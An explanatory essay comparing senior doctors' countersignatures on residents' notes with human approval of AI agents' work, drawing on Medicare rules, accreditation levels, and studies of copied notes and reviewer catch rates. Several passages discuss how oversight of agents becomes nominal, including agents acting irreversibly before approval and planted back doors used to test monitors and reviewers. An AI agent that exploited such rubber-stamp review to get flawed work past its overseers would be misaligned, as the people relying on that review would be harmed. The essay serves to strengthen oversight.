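# What Countersigning Trainee Work in Medicine Teaches About Human Sign-off on AI Agents' Work

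## What a countersignature says and when it is nominal

In teaching hospitals, senior doctors supervise qualified doctors who are still training in a specialty, and add a second signature, or countersignature, to much of what these trainees write. People now also approve the work of AI systems that act on their behalf, as when a programmer approves a command or a manager accepts a finished analysis. Sign-off is a person's approval that lets work by another person or an AI take effect or stand. The signature is the same whether the person approving checked the work closely or hardly looked at it. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, but most experiments on sign-off for AI work are recent.

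### From the resident's note to the attending's signature

A resident is a doctor in training, and an attending is a senior doctor who supervises residents. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programs in the United States. Its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) make the attending "ultimately responsible" for the patient, though every physician shares responsibility for their own part in the care. Residents gain independence gradually as they show they can handle it.

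Suppose a resident admits a patient with pneumonia on a Monday evening, examines her, and writes an admission note, then a progress note each day. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas *Resident Handbook* requires both kinds of note and expects progress notes to explain any change of diagnosis or treatment. The resident types only some of this text. At the two Seattle hospitals described in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, templates automatically import medication lists, vital signs and laboratory results.

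The resident also orders an antibiotic, probably without asking anyone. *Are Attendings Liable for Residents Negligence*, from CRICO, the malpractice insurer of Harvard's hospitals, treats routine orders as decisions an attending may properly leave to the resident. By the time the attending opens the note, the patient may have had several doses.

The attending's options depend on the record software. In the system that *Ownership of notes* describes, other clinicians can read the resident's note before it is countersigned, with a flag showing that the second signature is missing. The attending can just cosign the note, edit it, or add an attestation stating what she herself did. Any edits appear in the revision history. The University of Virginia's *Teaching Physician Documentation* (2024) provides a standard attestation, which states that the attending has personally interviewed and examined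 the patient, has reviewed the history, examination, assessment and plan, and agrees with or has edited every element of the note. Such wording is used partly because Medicare pays for a resident's work only on certain conditions. The attestation commits the attending to far more than a countersignature alone does, but she can insert it with a short typed command.

### Four things a signature may assert

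A signature can mean that the signer wrote the work, read it, agrees with it, or takes responsibility for it. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a signed electronic record to state what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship" (eCFR, *Signature manifestations*). That rule covers records that companies keep for the regulator. A bare countersignature on a hospital note has no such label, and institutions vary in how they interpret it.

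According to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Resident Supervision*, a 2015 reference card for attendings, a co-signature "implies" that the attending has reviewed the note and, unless she adds something to the contrary, concurs with it. But for a new outpatient or an emergency visit, the department does not accept a co-signature alone, and wants the attending's own note, her addendum, or the resident's description of her involvement. YKHC, an Alaskan health corporation, prefers in its *Resident Supervision Guideline* that an attending co-sign every note, so that there is still someone on staff to contact if a test result arrives six weeks later. A signature can serve that purpose even if the attending never read the note. One of Virginia's stock phrases states only that the attending "provided general supervision and was available".

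In *Electronic health records*, Victoroff (2012) satirizes the confusion over what a signature means. His plaintiff's lawyer takes it to certify every word and blank space in the record, while his resident, hospitalist or partner regards co-signing as a "meaningless administrative ritual" that keeps work moving. The examples show how differently people can interpret the same signature, but Victoroff, a physician and liability consultant, calls them burlesque, so they are not evidence of how often doctors sign notes they haven't read.

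A supervisor can be responsible for trainees' work without having read or agreed to anything. The Ohio Supreme Court faced such a case in *Lownsbury v. VanBuren* (2002). In January 1995 a doctor at Akron City Hospital sent Cathy Lownsbury to have her labor induced. The obstetrics residents ran another test instead and discharged her the same day. The plaintiffs alleged that the test ran for two hours and twenty minutes and showed signs of fetal distress, but that only eighteen minutes of the tracing were ever reviewed. Four days later she gave birth to a daughter with severe brain damage. The supervising obstetrician, Dr. Stover, had never seen her, had heard nothing about her from the residents, and did not know she was in the hospital. Two lower courts held that he therefore owed her no duty.

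The Ohio Supreme Court reversed, holding that a doctor who takes on the supervision of residents can owe a duty to a patient with whom he had no direct or indirect contact. The court reasoned that otherwise he could escape the obligation by not supervising at all. It did not find Dr. Stover negligent. It sent the case back for trial, leaving open whether he had agreed to supervise the residents actively or only to wait in his room until they called. AANS Neurosurgeon, a magazine of American neurosurgeons, reports that courts differ widely on when a supervisor's duty begins.

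The court did not rely on a countersignature in its reasoning. The duty came from the role, and a signature only records who holds it. A hospital can therefore have an accountable person's name on every note without anyone checking the notes. The threat of liability may push attendings to read more carefully, but a signature does not show whether they do.

### Signing for an AI agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act, for example by changing files or sending a prescription. In programming, where agents are heavily used, a person may sign off at three points. The agent may first present a plan, which the user accepts or rejects. It may also ask before a single action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent by default asked users before it ran a command or modified a file. Finally, the agent may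 hand over a finished product, usually a pull request, which is a set of code changes to be reviewed before they join the shared code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that agents at the self-driving company Nuro work overnight and return pull requests for review by morning, much as an attending arrives to find the night's notes. For many users, the new default replaced approval of single actions with an automated check.

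The reviewer sees something different at each point. A plan doesn't show mistakes made in carrying it out. A single command may look harmless to someone who has lost track of the others. The finished product shows the result but hides much of how the agent reached it, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors. If an agent does something irreversible before it asks for approval, the person has received a notification and has no control, in the terms of *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). An attending who countersigns on Tuesday for an antibiotic started on Monday likewise has no control over the first dose, though she can still stop the next.

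*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that as agents' chains of action grow longer, approving each action becomes impossible. It recommends that humans make decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

Signing off on an agent's work differs from countersigning a resident's in two ways that affect what the signature is worth. First, responsibility for an agent's work rests only on people and companies, whereas a resident who negligently orders the wrong drug can be held independently responsible, as CRICO notes. The second difference is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this tendency. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in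 which dermatologists' accuracy fell when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Attendings can also trust a good resident too much, so this second difference may be one of degree.

### A test for nominal sign-off

Regulators already distinguish real from empty approval. Under British data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The Information Commissioner's Office explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that the involvement must be active and more than a "rubber stamp". This can be measured by asking whether the signer would still have approved the work if it had been wrong, in which case the sign-off is nominal.

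Suppose the pneumonia patient's chart records a penicillin allergy, but the resident's plan includes a penicillin. An attending's sign-off is a real check if she would have stopped this plan, and nominal if she would have signed it anyway. That difference exists even when the plan is fine, though on those days no one can see it. Now suppose the resident wrote "lungs clear" without listening to the chest. An attending could read every word of the note and miss this. To catch it, she needs an independent look, which is a check of the primary material (the patient, the scan, the code) and not only of the worker's own account. Her sign-off may therefore be real for wrong drugs but nominal for invented findings.

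Overload can make approval nominal without anyone deciding that it should be. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more work than they can examine, institutions keep operating and keep issuing formal approvals. Some reviewers approve or reject submissions in batches, and others go by the submitter's reputation. An attending who signs a trusted resident's notes without reading them is relying on reputation. Her trust may be well founded, but it would be the same even if the note she was signing were wrong.

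A signer's own impression is a poor guide to whether the check was real. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers had arranged for the agent's code to contain a defect that passed the automatic checks. They had told participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which again suggests that a check can be real for one error and close to nominal for the next. The participants were young and mostly of intermediate skill, so the percentages may not carry over to professional reviewers, though the mismatch between confidence and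 result is harder to dismiss.

### Approval rate and catch rate

Organizations can easily measure a reviewer's approval rate, the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that the reviewer lets through. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops or corrects. If 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 and a reviewer who rejects 30 at random both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of 3% on average.

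| Reviewer | Wrong outputs stopped | Right outputs stopped | Approval rate | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the 30 wrong outputs | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects 30 outputs at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% | about 3% | about 29 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 30 |

The random reviewer would catch 0.9 errors per batch on average (30 × 30/1,000), and in about two batches out of five he would catch none. Yet his approval rate is the same as the perfect reviewer's. Anthropic reports that same rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, and we can't tell from the rate alone which of the two reviewers those users resemble. The random reviewer also sends work back regularly, so he passes the appearance test that someone who approves everything would fail.

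If p is the error rate of the work and d is the catch rate, the share of outputs that are still wrong after review is

p(1 − d).

The formula assumes that every caught error is corrected properly and that the review introduces no new ones. With p at 3%, the perfect reviewer leaves an error rate of 0.03 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the random one leaves 0.03 × (1 − 0.03), or 2.91%. If rejected outputs are thrown away instead of corrected, the random reviewer doesn't lower the error rate at all. He passes 970 of every 1,000 outputs, and about 29 of those are wrong, which is still 3%.

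A high catch rate is not enough by itself, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. The share of right outputs that the reviewer stops, the false-alarm rate, has to stand beside it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) combines the two with signal detection theory, a standard way to describe how well people tell signal from noise:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

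where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The random reviewer stops 3% of the wrong outputs and 3% of the right ones, so his sensitivity is zero. That is the counterfactual test in numbers: his decision does not depend on whether the work is wrong.

Real reviewers fall in between. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checking an AI's judgments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct judgments, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. At these rates, reviewers of the 1,000 outputs above would stop 13 of the 30 errors along with 97 sound outputs, and would approve 89% of the total. Someone who rejected 11% of the work at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about three errors.

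By the same formula, a 3% error rate with a reviewer who catches 90% of errors leaves 0.3% of the work wrong, the same as a 0.3% error rate with no reviewer. In practice, the worker's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate are unlikely to move independently. Signal detection theory implies that a reviewer should demand stronger evidence before rejecting work when errors are rare. If missing an error is as bad as rejecting correct work, and 3% of outputs are wrong, a warning sign justifies rejection only if it is at least 32 times as likely in wrong work as in right work. With 0.3% wrong, it must be 332 times as likely. The threshold falls as missed errors become more harmful. So as residents or agents improve, a sensible reviewer may approve more work and catch a smaller share of the remaining errors without being negligent.

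How much the reviewer looks at also matters. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as the reviewer of drafts based on companies' financial statements. Each lookup gave the model an independent view of one line of the original statement. With one lookup, it caught about a third of the planted defects, and with nine it caught all of them. If 3% of outputs had errors, one lookup would leave about 2% of outputs wrong and nine would leave none.

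Measuring d requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and the reviewer's own decisions cannot show that. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes controlled tests in which companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout their agents' activity and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. A planted flaw in work that no person opens therefore counts as a miss unless the monitors catch it. Hospitals have less freedom to plant errors, because a wrong dose in a live chart could reach the patient. Medical researchers have mostly had to estimate the attending's catch rate indirectly, from records, second readings of the same cases and patient outcomes.

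## Rules on what must stand behind the signature

Medicare, the US federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays attendings a fee for treating patients. It supports residents separately, through training payments to hospitals. An attending who billed for a visit that a resident carried out alone would be charging Medicare for work it already supports. Medicare therefore had to decide what an attending must do to earn the fee, and how anyone could tell later that she had done it. Its rules show what an institution that pays for supervision came to require.

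### Presence for the key portion

The central rule is section 415.172 of *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. When a resident takes part in a service, Medicare pays the attending only if she was present during its "key portion", and the medical record must document that she was there. Palmetto GBA's *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, defines physical presence as being in the same room as the patient, or in the same curtained area of a shared room.

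How much the attending must see depends on the work. Most of the requirements below come from the federal regulations, but those for short procedures, timed care and scans come from the American College of Emergency Physicians' advice to its members, the *Teaching Physician Guidelines FAQ*.

| Work the resident does | What the attending must do to be paid |
|---|---|
| Hospital visit | Be there for the part that determines the level of the bill |
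| Surgery | Be there for all critical portions and immediately available throughout; she may miss the opening and closing |
| Endoscopy | Be there for the entire viewing |
| Procedure under five minutes | Be there for all of it |
| Critical care billed by time | Be there for all the time billed |
| Psychiatric session | Observe it, if need be through a one-way mirror or by video |
| Reading a scan | Review the image herself, as well as the resident's reading |

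Scans are the exception, because the attending can review them hours after the resident does. She still has to look at the images, and according to ACEP, Medicare pays nothing for a reading that she only countersigns. The difference makes sense if the aim is an independent look, because a scan doesn't change in the meantime, whereas nobody can watch an operation after it ends unless someone recorded it.

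The rule is weak in one respect because, as Palmetto GBA notes, the attending herself determines which part of a service is the key portion. She therefore has considerable say over how much of an ordinary visit she must attend, though she has none for an endoscopy or care billed by the minute.

The payment rule for anesthesia has the most detailed conditions. A physician may direct up to four anesthetics at once while other qualified staff carry them out. For each one, she must examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the plan, take part personally in the most demanding stages, monitor at frequent intervals, stay available for emergencies and provide the care needed afterward. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, she alone must document all this. The rule does not settle whether patients do worse as she takes on more cases.

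### The audits of the 1990s

The government published these regulations in December 1995. Around the same time, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, began auditing teaching hospitals in a program called Physicians at Teaching Hospitals, or PATH. The auditors checked attendings' bills against patients' records for evidence that the attending had personally taken part in the care. If they found a resident's note with only a countersignature under it, they treated the bill as unsupported. They also looked for attendings who had billed for a higher level of service than the record justified.

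Medical schools and hospitals objected that the auditors were judging old bills by a standard that the government had not made clear at the time. The audits also could not show how often attendings had been absent, because an attending who had examined the patient but written nothing about it left the same record as one who had never seen the patient. The audits did show that a countersignature could not prove the attending had been involved.

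Hospitals responded by teaching attendings what to write. The audits have ended, but their name is still in use. UBMD's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns & Residents* (2025), from a physicians' group in Buffalo, New York, calls the Medicare conditions "PATH requirements" and the attending's stored phrase the "PATH macro".

### Phrases accepted and refused

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, relaxed the paperwork in 2002. CMS's *Medicare Carriers Manual, Transmittal 1780* (2002) made clear that attendings need not repeat what the resident had already documented. They still had to add something of their own, and AAPC's *CMS Educates Teaching Physicians on Documentation Requirements*, a news brief from an association of medical coders, lists several phrases that the agency would not accept. The lists were still in force in CMS's *E/M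 Service Documentation Provided by Students* (2018), which gives these examples among others:

| Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|
| "I saw and evaluated the patient", with agreement to the resident's findings and plan | "Patient seen and evaluated." |
| "I was present with the resident during the history and exam", with discussion and agreement | "Discussed with resident. Agree." |
| "I saw the patient with the resident", with agreement | "Seen and agree." |
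| "I saw and examined the patient", with agreement except that a heart murmur is louder and needs an ultrasound | "Agree with above." |
| | "Rounded, Reviewed, Agree." |
| | A legible countersignature alone |

An attending could write "Agree with above" from home. CMS rejected this and the other phrases on the right because a reader could not tell from them whether the attending was present, evaluated the patient or had any involvement with the plan.

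The University of Virginia requires its doctors to use "I", "me" or "my" in their statements. It accepts "I saw the patient" but not "Patient seen", which is true even if only the resident saw the patient. With "I", the attending claims that she saw the patient herself, which is false if she didn't.

More than a year after the 2002 change, AAPC's *Teaching Physicians a Year Later Coders Still Nervous About Documentation Rules* reported coders' complaints that some attendings were adding so little that their additions came close to the forbidden "rubber-stamp" phrases. Some hospital compliance staff wanted attendings to write more than Medicare required. Both complaints were about how much doctors wrote, so we can't tell from them whether doctors were checking less.

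### When someone else records the attending's presence

Until 2019, attending physicians had to document their own participation, and a resident's note that the attending had been present was not sufficient. CMS's *Documentation of Evaluation and Management Services of Teaching Physicians* (2019) changed this by allowing notes by physicians, residents or nurses to demonstrate the attending's presence. It also dropped the lists of acceptable and unacceptable phrases.

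The reform did not change what the attending must do. ACEP stresses that it changed who may document a service but not what the record must contain. The attending must sign and date the note, which must show that she was present and took part in managing the patient. In 2025, UBMD still taught four of the old refused phrases and warned that an electronic signature does not count as an attestation. Hospitals still follow the old list of phrases as a precaution, though it is no longer a federal list.

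When a nurse records that the attending examined the patient at ten o'clock, her note may be better evidence than the attending's own statement. A resident's note is weaker evidence than the nurse's because he is vouching for the supervision of his own work, and the attending may be grading him. If he adds "seen with Dr. Smith" out of habit when she never saw the patient, and she signs without reading, both of them have attested to a visit that didn't happen.

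CMS similarly lets an attending verify a medical student's note instead of writing her own, but she must personally perform or repeat the physical examination and the medical decision-making. The writing seems the right place to save effort, because retyping a student's findings does not test them.

### Where Medicare accepts less than full presence

Under an exception for some primary care clinics, Medicare pays for a resident's visit even if the attending never enters the room. The resident must have completed more than six months of training, and the visit must be of low or middle complexity. The attending may direct no more than four residents at a time, must be immediately available and can have no other duties. She must also review the history, examination, diagnosis and record of tests and treatments with each resident during or right after each visit, and the record must show how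 much she took part. If the visit needs more than the exception covers, the resident has to call her in, as UBMD explains.

This primary care exception lets the attending discuss the visit promptly with the resident instead of being present. The discussion checks the resident's reasoning but not what he saw or heard. Every resident qualifies after six months, regardless of the quality of his work. Residents with less than six months can be among the four the attending supervises, but the attending must be in the room for the key portions of their visits.

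Medicare claims for a resident's work carry the code GC under the ordinary rule and GE under the exception. Anyone analyzing the claims can therefore separate visits billed with an attending present from those billed without one, which a countersignature would not allow.

Medicare's claims manual also lets a teaching surgeon bill for two overlapping operations if she is present for the critical portions of both, so those portions cannot take place at the same time. She may turn to the second patient once the critical portions of the first operation are over, but another qualified surgeon must then be ready to help the resident she left. She must personally document her presence for the critical portions of each operation. If three operations overlap, Medicare treats her role as supervision for the hospital and pays no surgeon's fee. The rule depends heavily on the surgeon's own judgment of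 which portions are critical, and a narrow definition lets her leave earlier.

The newest substitute for being in the room is a live audio and video link, which attendings can use at training sites outside metropolitan areas. The Code of Federal Regulations requires records there to show whether the attending was present in person or by video, and to describe the specific portions she watched remotely. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes increased pay rates for physicians in 2026* reports that CMS permanently allowed virtual supervision in both rural and urban areas, but only for telehealth visits in which the patient, resident and attending all join by video. An attending in a city therefore can't meet the presence requirement by video while her resident examines a patient on the ward.

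The rules may loosen further. According to *CMS Releases CY27 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule*, from the AAMC, which represents US medical schools, CMS proposed to allow virtual supervision of telehealth visits when either the resident or the attending is with the patient, and to extend the primary care exception to office visits of every complexity. CMS issued the final rule for 2027 on November 4, 2026, and hospitals will need to check it before they rewrite their attestations.

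### The accreditor's three levels

Medicare's rules determine who gets paid. The ACGME's accreditation requirements govern how closely a resident must be supervised, whoever is paying for the patient's care, and they define three levels of supervision.

Under **direct supervision**, the attending is physically with the resident during the key portions of the encounter, or follows it live by video or a similar link. For example, the attending might stand beside a resident who is threading a catheter into a large vein in the neck. First-year residents must start with the attending physically present.

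Under **indirect supervision**, the attending is immediately available for guidance and can step in to supervise directly, but is not there or watching. A resident works at this level when admitting the pneumonia patient on Monday evening with the attending ready to answer a call and come to the bedside.

With **oversight**, the attending reviews the work and gives feedback after the care is over. A senior resident might adjust a stable patient's blood pressure medication in clinic and go through the visit with the attending later that day.

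These levels are coarser than the five-step scale of the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate, but unlike a signature, they show whether the supervisor could have intervened. They also apply before the work starts, since programs have to decide in advance which residents may do what, with how much supervision, and when they must contact the attending.

Under indirect supervision, the attending is available but learns of a problem only if the resident recognizes it and calls. A resident who is confidently wrong can therefore go unsupervised in practice even when everyone meets the requirement.

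### How far the wording can be trusted

An attending can satisfy both sets of rules without performing the act they are meant to ensure. Medicare allows attendings to use a macro, a command that inserts ready-made text, if they add it personally in a password-protected system. The record is insufficient if the resident and the attending both use only macros, but according to Palmetto GBA either of them may supply the part written for that patient. The attending's whole contribution to the record can therefore be a stock sentence, added to a resident's note that may also contain copied text. In ACEP's sample statement, the attending repeats the legal test, that she "performed critical or key portions of the service", without saying what she did.

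Some hospitals try to make the phrase harder to insert without thinking. UBMD tells attendings to update the macro at every encounter with something unique to the patient. It also passes on advice from National Government Services, another Medicare contractor, to add clinical detail, such as agreement with Dr. Smith's finding of an aortic murmur and his plan for an echocardiogram. But an attending could take that detail straight from Dr. Smith's note. The examples that CMS used to give are more convincing: the murmur has become louder, the legs are weaker than the resident recorded, or the symptoms fit an inflamed heart lining better than a lack of blood to the heart muscle. An attending is unlikely to have copied these from the resident's note, because they contradict it. When the resident is right, she has nothing to contradict, but she can still add an observation of her own, such as how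 the patient was breathing when she saw him.

Rules that exist to police billing have a deeper limit, which is that they don't measure whether the attending would have caught a mistake. On review, her entries and the resident's must together justify the medical need for the service and the level charged. CMS's provision for late-night admissions lets the attending see the pneumonia patient with the penicillin allergy on Tuesday morning, agree with the resident's note and bill for Tuesday, though the first doses have already been given. Even an attending who came in on Monday night and watched the whole examination might never have opened the allergy list. She could truthfully say she was present, but her sign-off would be nominal for the allergy error.

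The best defense of the rules is that a specific statement can at least be proved false. Suppose a surgeon attests that she was present for the critical portions of two operations, and operating room records show that both portions were under way at 10:15. One of her statements must be false. If she had written only "agree" on both charts, the same records would prove nothing against her. Access logs, clinic schedules and the patient's memory can also expose a false "I examined the patient." A false claim to Medicare can bring heavy penalties.

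That defense holds only if someone checks evidence outside the chart. An auditor who only searches notes for the right sentence will pass every attending whose macro inserts it. The defense also covers only the acts that the statement names. So the Medicare wording is much stronger evidence of the attending's presence than a countersignature is, but only weak evidence that her presence made the work safer.

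### What an attestation for an agent's work would state

Many approvals of AI agents' work are at the level of "Seen and agree". A programmer who clicks "approve" on a set of code changes, or types "looks good", leaves no way to determine what she opened. An attestation comparable to Medicare's might read:

> I read every change to the refund code in this version and ran two refunds of my own. I did not open the configuration files. I approved this version before release. The agent had rounded yen amounts incorrectly, and I fixed the error.

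The first sentence identifies the version the reviewer approved, since an agent can keep changing its work after approval, and states how she examined the work independently. Code, like a scan, can be examined later, so she need not have watched the agent write it. A live web page or customer database that the agent consulted may have changed by the time she reviews the work, so someone would have to save a copy when the agent used it or watch the agent at work.

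The reviewer names what she left unread, which Medicare does not ask of an attending. An organization could go further and specify the key portions itself, as Medicare does for endoscopy, instead of letting the person who has to read them choose. For example, it might require a reviewer to inspect every step that deletes data or spends money. The statement about timing matters because approval after release is closer to the ACGME's oversight than to direct supervision, and the record should show which took place.

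The attestation should also record how many other agents the reviewer was supervising at the time. Medicare's limits of four residents or four anesthetics imply that a supervisor's attention is finite, but they give no reason to think that four is the right number for agents.

The agent should not write any of this on the reviewer's behalf. Medicare now lets a resident document the attending's presence, but a resident, unlike an agent, is a licensed professional who can be held responsible for a false note. Software logs are better evidence of what an agent's reviewer did. They can record which files she opened, for how long, and whether she ran the tests she claims to have run, which is more than most hospitals can find out about a visit to the bedside. They cannot show whether she understood the files she opened.

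## Analyses of records: copied notes and unread notes

A hospital's record system keeps every signed note and usually logs who wrote each one and who opened it. Without watching anyone at work, researchers can search these records for signs that a doctor signed a note they hadn't checked. They have mainly looked for text that doctors copied from older notes and for notes that nobody else ever opened.

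### How doctors clone notes

Doctors call a note cloned when much of it repeats an earlier one. On Tuesday, the resident treating the pneumonia patient can fill most of his note without typing. He can copy all of Monday's note and update it, or paste in passages from elsewhere in the chart, such as another doctor's examination findings. The template supplies headings, stock phrases and automatically imported results.

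Copied and imported text go wrong in different ways. An imported potassium level is normally current, because the software fetches it from the laboratory. A copied sentence is as old as its source, and it stays in the notes until someone deletes it. A template's stock phrase, such as "lungs clear", may never have been true of the patient.

One way to detect copied text is to trace where each character came from. Epic, a widely used record system, logs whether the author typed, imported or copied it. The software hides this information by default, but clinicians can choose to see it, according to Healthcare IT News' *EHRs are overflowing with copy-and-paste records, JAMA study shows*. An attending about to countersign therefore can't tell which sentences the resident wrote that day unless she turns the display on.

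Researchers can also compare the text of successive notes. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. If Monday's note contains "She still needs two liters of oxygen by nasal tube" and the resident copies that sentence on Tuesday, all ten words count as duplicated. If he changes "two" to "three" and the surrounding text is new, the longest matching run is six words, so the whole sentence counts as new. That is reasonable here because he updated the finding, but a stale sentence that he only reworded would also count as new. The method also can't distinguish copied text from a template's stock phrases.

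### How much doctors copy

In 2017 Michael Wang, Raman Khanna and Nader Najafi of the University of California, San Francisco, published the best-known study based on Epic's character log. They analyzed 23,630 progress notes that 460 medical students, residents and hospitalists (doctors who specialize in hospital patients) had written on general medicine wards over eight months. In the average note, the author had typed only 18% of the text, while about half was copied and about a third imported.

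Trade reports often added the last two figures together. The headline of Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, for example, gave the total as 82% "copied, imported". That total is a poor measure of how much of a note is out of date, because it includes the morning's laboratory results.

Residents typed a smaller share of their notes than the others did. *How original?*, the conference abstract of the same work, gives 11.8% for residents, 14.1% for hospitalists and 16.2% for students. These are probably medians, since all three are below the overall average of 18%. The figures exclude attestations and addenda, so they cover what residents gave attendings to sign, not what the attendings added.

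Attendings also copy notes. Thornton, Schold and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence of copied information by attendings and residents*, ran plagiarism-detection software on 2,068 notes that 62 residents and 11 attendings wrote in a Cleveland intensive care unit. At least a fifth of the text was copied in 82% of the residents' notes and 74% of the attendings'. Attendings copied more per note, 61% of the text compared with 55% for residents. When attendings returned after at least a day off, they copied from their own earlier notes, which were at least two days old, 94% of the time, and residents did so 66% of the time.

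The copied share ranged from 41% to 82% among the attendings and was not associated with any patient characteristic, so copying seems to have depended more on the attending's habits than on the case. With this much copying, an attending's own note may contain little that she observed that day, even though it looks like a second opinion on the resident's.

More recent notes are longer and contain less original text. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Over the whole period, the median length of residents' notes was 10,690 characters, about three and a half single-spaced pages per patient per day. The attendings' own notes were less than a fifth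 as long, and their copied share did not change.

In the largest study, Steinkamp and his coauthors examined all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. They found that 50.1% of the words repeated earlier text about the same patient. Just over half of the repeated text came from the note's own author, and the rest came from someone else. In the common types of physician note they followed over time, the duplicated share rose from 33% to 54%.

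These percentages are not strictly comparable. *Copy-Pasting in Patients' Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)* lists definitions of copying ranging from a match of more than four words to a match of 40 words in a row. In all the studies, though, much of what attendings sign is old text.

### One false sentence and six signatures

Copied text is harmless while it is true, but it can become false without anyone noticing. In an invented case, a nurse inserts a bladder catheter in the pneumonia patient on Monday night, and the resident types "bladder catheter in place".

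| Day | The patient | The resident's note | Signatures under a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Has a catheter | Typed; attending signs next morning | 0 |
| Tuesday | Has a catheter | Copied from Monday; attending signs | 0 |
| Wednesday | Nurse removes the catheter at 11 a.m. | Copied from Tuesday, signed at 4 p.m.; attending signs that evening | 2 |
| Thursday | No catheter | A covering resident copies Wednesday's note; attending signs | 4 |
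| Friday | No catheter | The first resident copies Thursday's note; a new attending signs | 6 |

On Saturday the patient has a fever. The doctor on call sees the catheter recorded in five consecutive notes. The notes have ten signatures between them, but all ten depend on what one person observed on Monday. The doctor suspects a urinary infection and may be slower to check the patient's lungs.

Nobody in this case was grossly careless. Wednesday's attending saw the catheter on her morning round. Thursday's attending listened to the patient's chest and could truthfully attest that she had examined the patient. The sentence about the catheter was plausible, so only an independent check of the patient or of the nurse's record of removing the catheter would have exposed the error.

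Real notes contain similar sentences. At the two Seattle hospitals in *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes*, one note listed surgery for "today" when surgeons had operated the day before. Another still included a plan for an MRI scan whose results appeared elsewhere in the same note. In Portland, a copied sentence described a patient as improving and coming off dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. By then the patient had worsened and was back on the drug.

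Grattan and colleagues tried to count such errors. One reviewer compared the copied text in 173 residents' notes with orders, medication records, scan reports and specialists' advice. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes had at least one. In 18 notes, the physical examination consisted entirely of text from another author, so an attending who signed one of them had no description of the examination in the signing resident's own words.

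The error count doesn't show that copied sentences are wrong more often than typed ones, because the study has no matching count for typed text. Of the 521 errors, 320 were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan didn't mention. The reviewer couldn't see the typed or imported text, so the resident might have mentioned some of the omitted details elsewhere in the note. Only 58 errors were statements that had once been true. These were also the only errors that became more common as the copied share of the note rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22).

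### False findings that are not copies

Healthcare IT News' *Doctors make more note-taking mistakes with EHRs than paper records* describes an older study of 500 notes from Beaumont Hospital in Michigan, written before and after the hospital replaced paper notes with electronic ones in 2012. To identify false findings, the researchers chose conditions whose physical signs don't change, such as an amputated leg or permanent weakness on one side after a stroke. If a note describes two normal legs in a patient who has one, it must be wrong. The rate of inaccurate findings was 4.4% in the paper notes and 24.4% in the electronic ones.

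These were each patient's first progress notes, so a long chain of daily copying can't explain the difference. Templates that fill in a normal examination are a more likely cause. The hospital's doctors were also new to the software, and the gap may have narrowed as they got used to it. We also can't tell from inaccurate findings which kind of chart left out more.

Software that matches copied text can't detect an invented examination, because the false sentence may be newly typed. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency medicine residents through 180 patient visits. The residents believed they were in a study of how they spent their time. The researchers then compared the observers' records with the final notes, which both the resident and the attending had signed.

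Observers could confirm only 53% of the body systems that the notes described as examined, even after the researchers excluded entries too vague to verify. For questions about symptoms, the figure was 38.5%. More than half the notes listed all other symptoms as negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 body systems, but the typical recording supported five.

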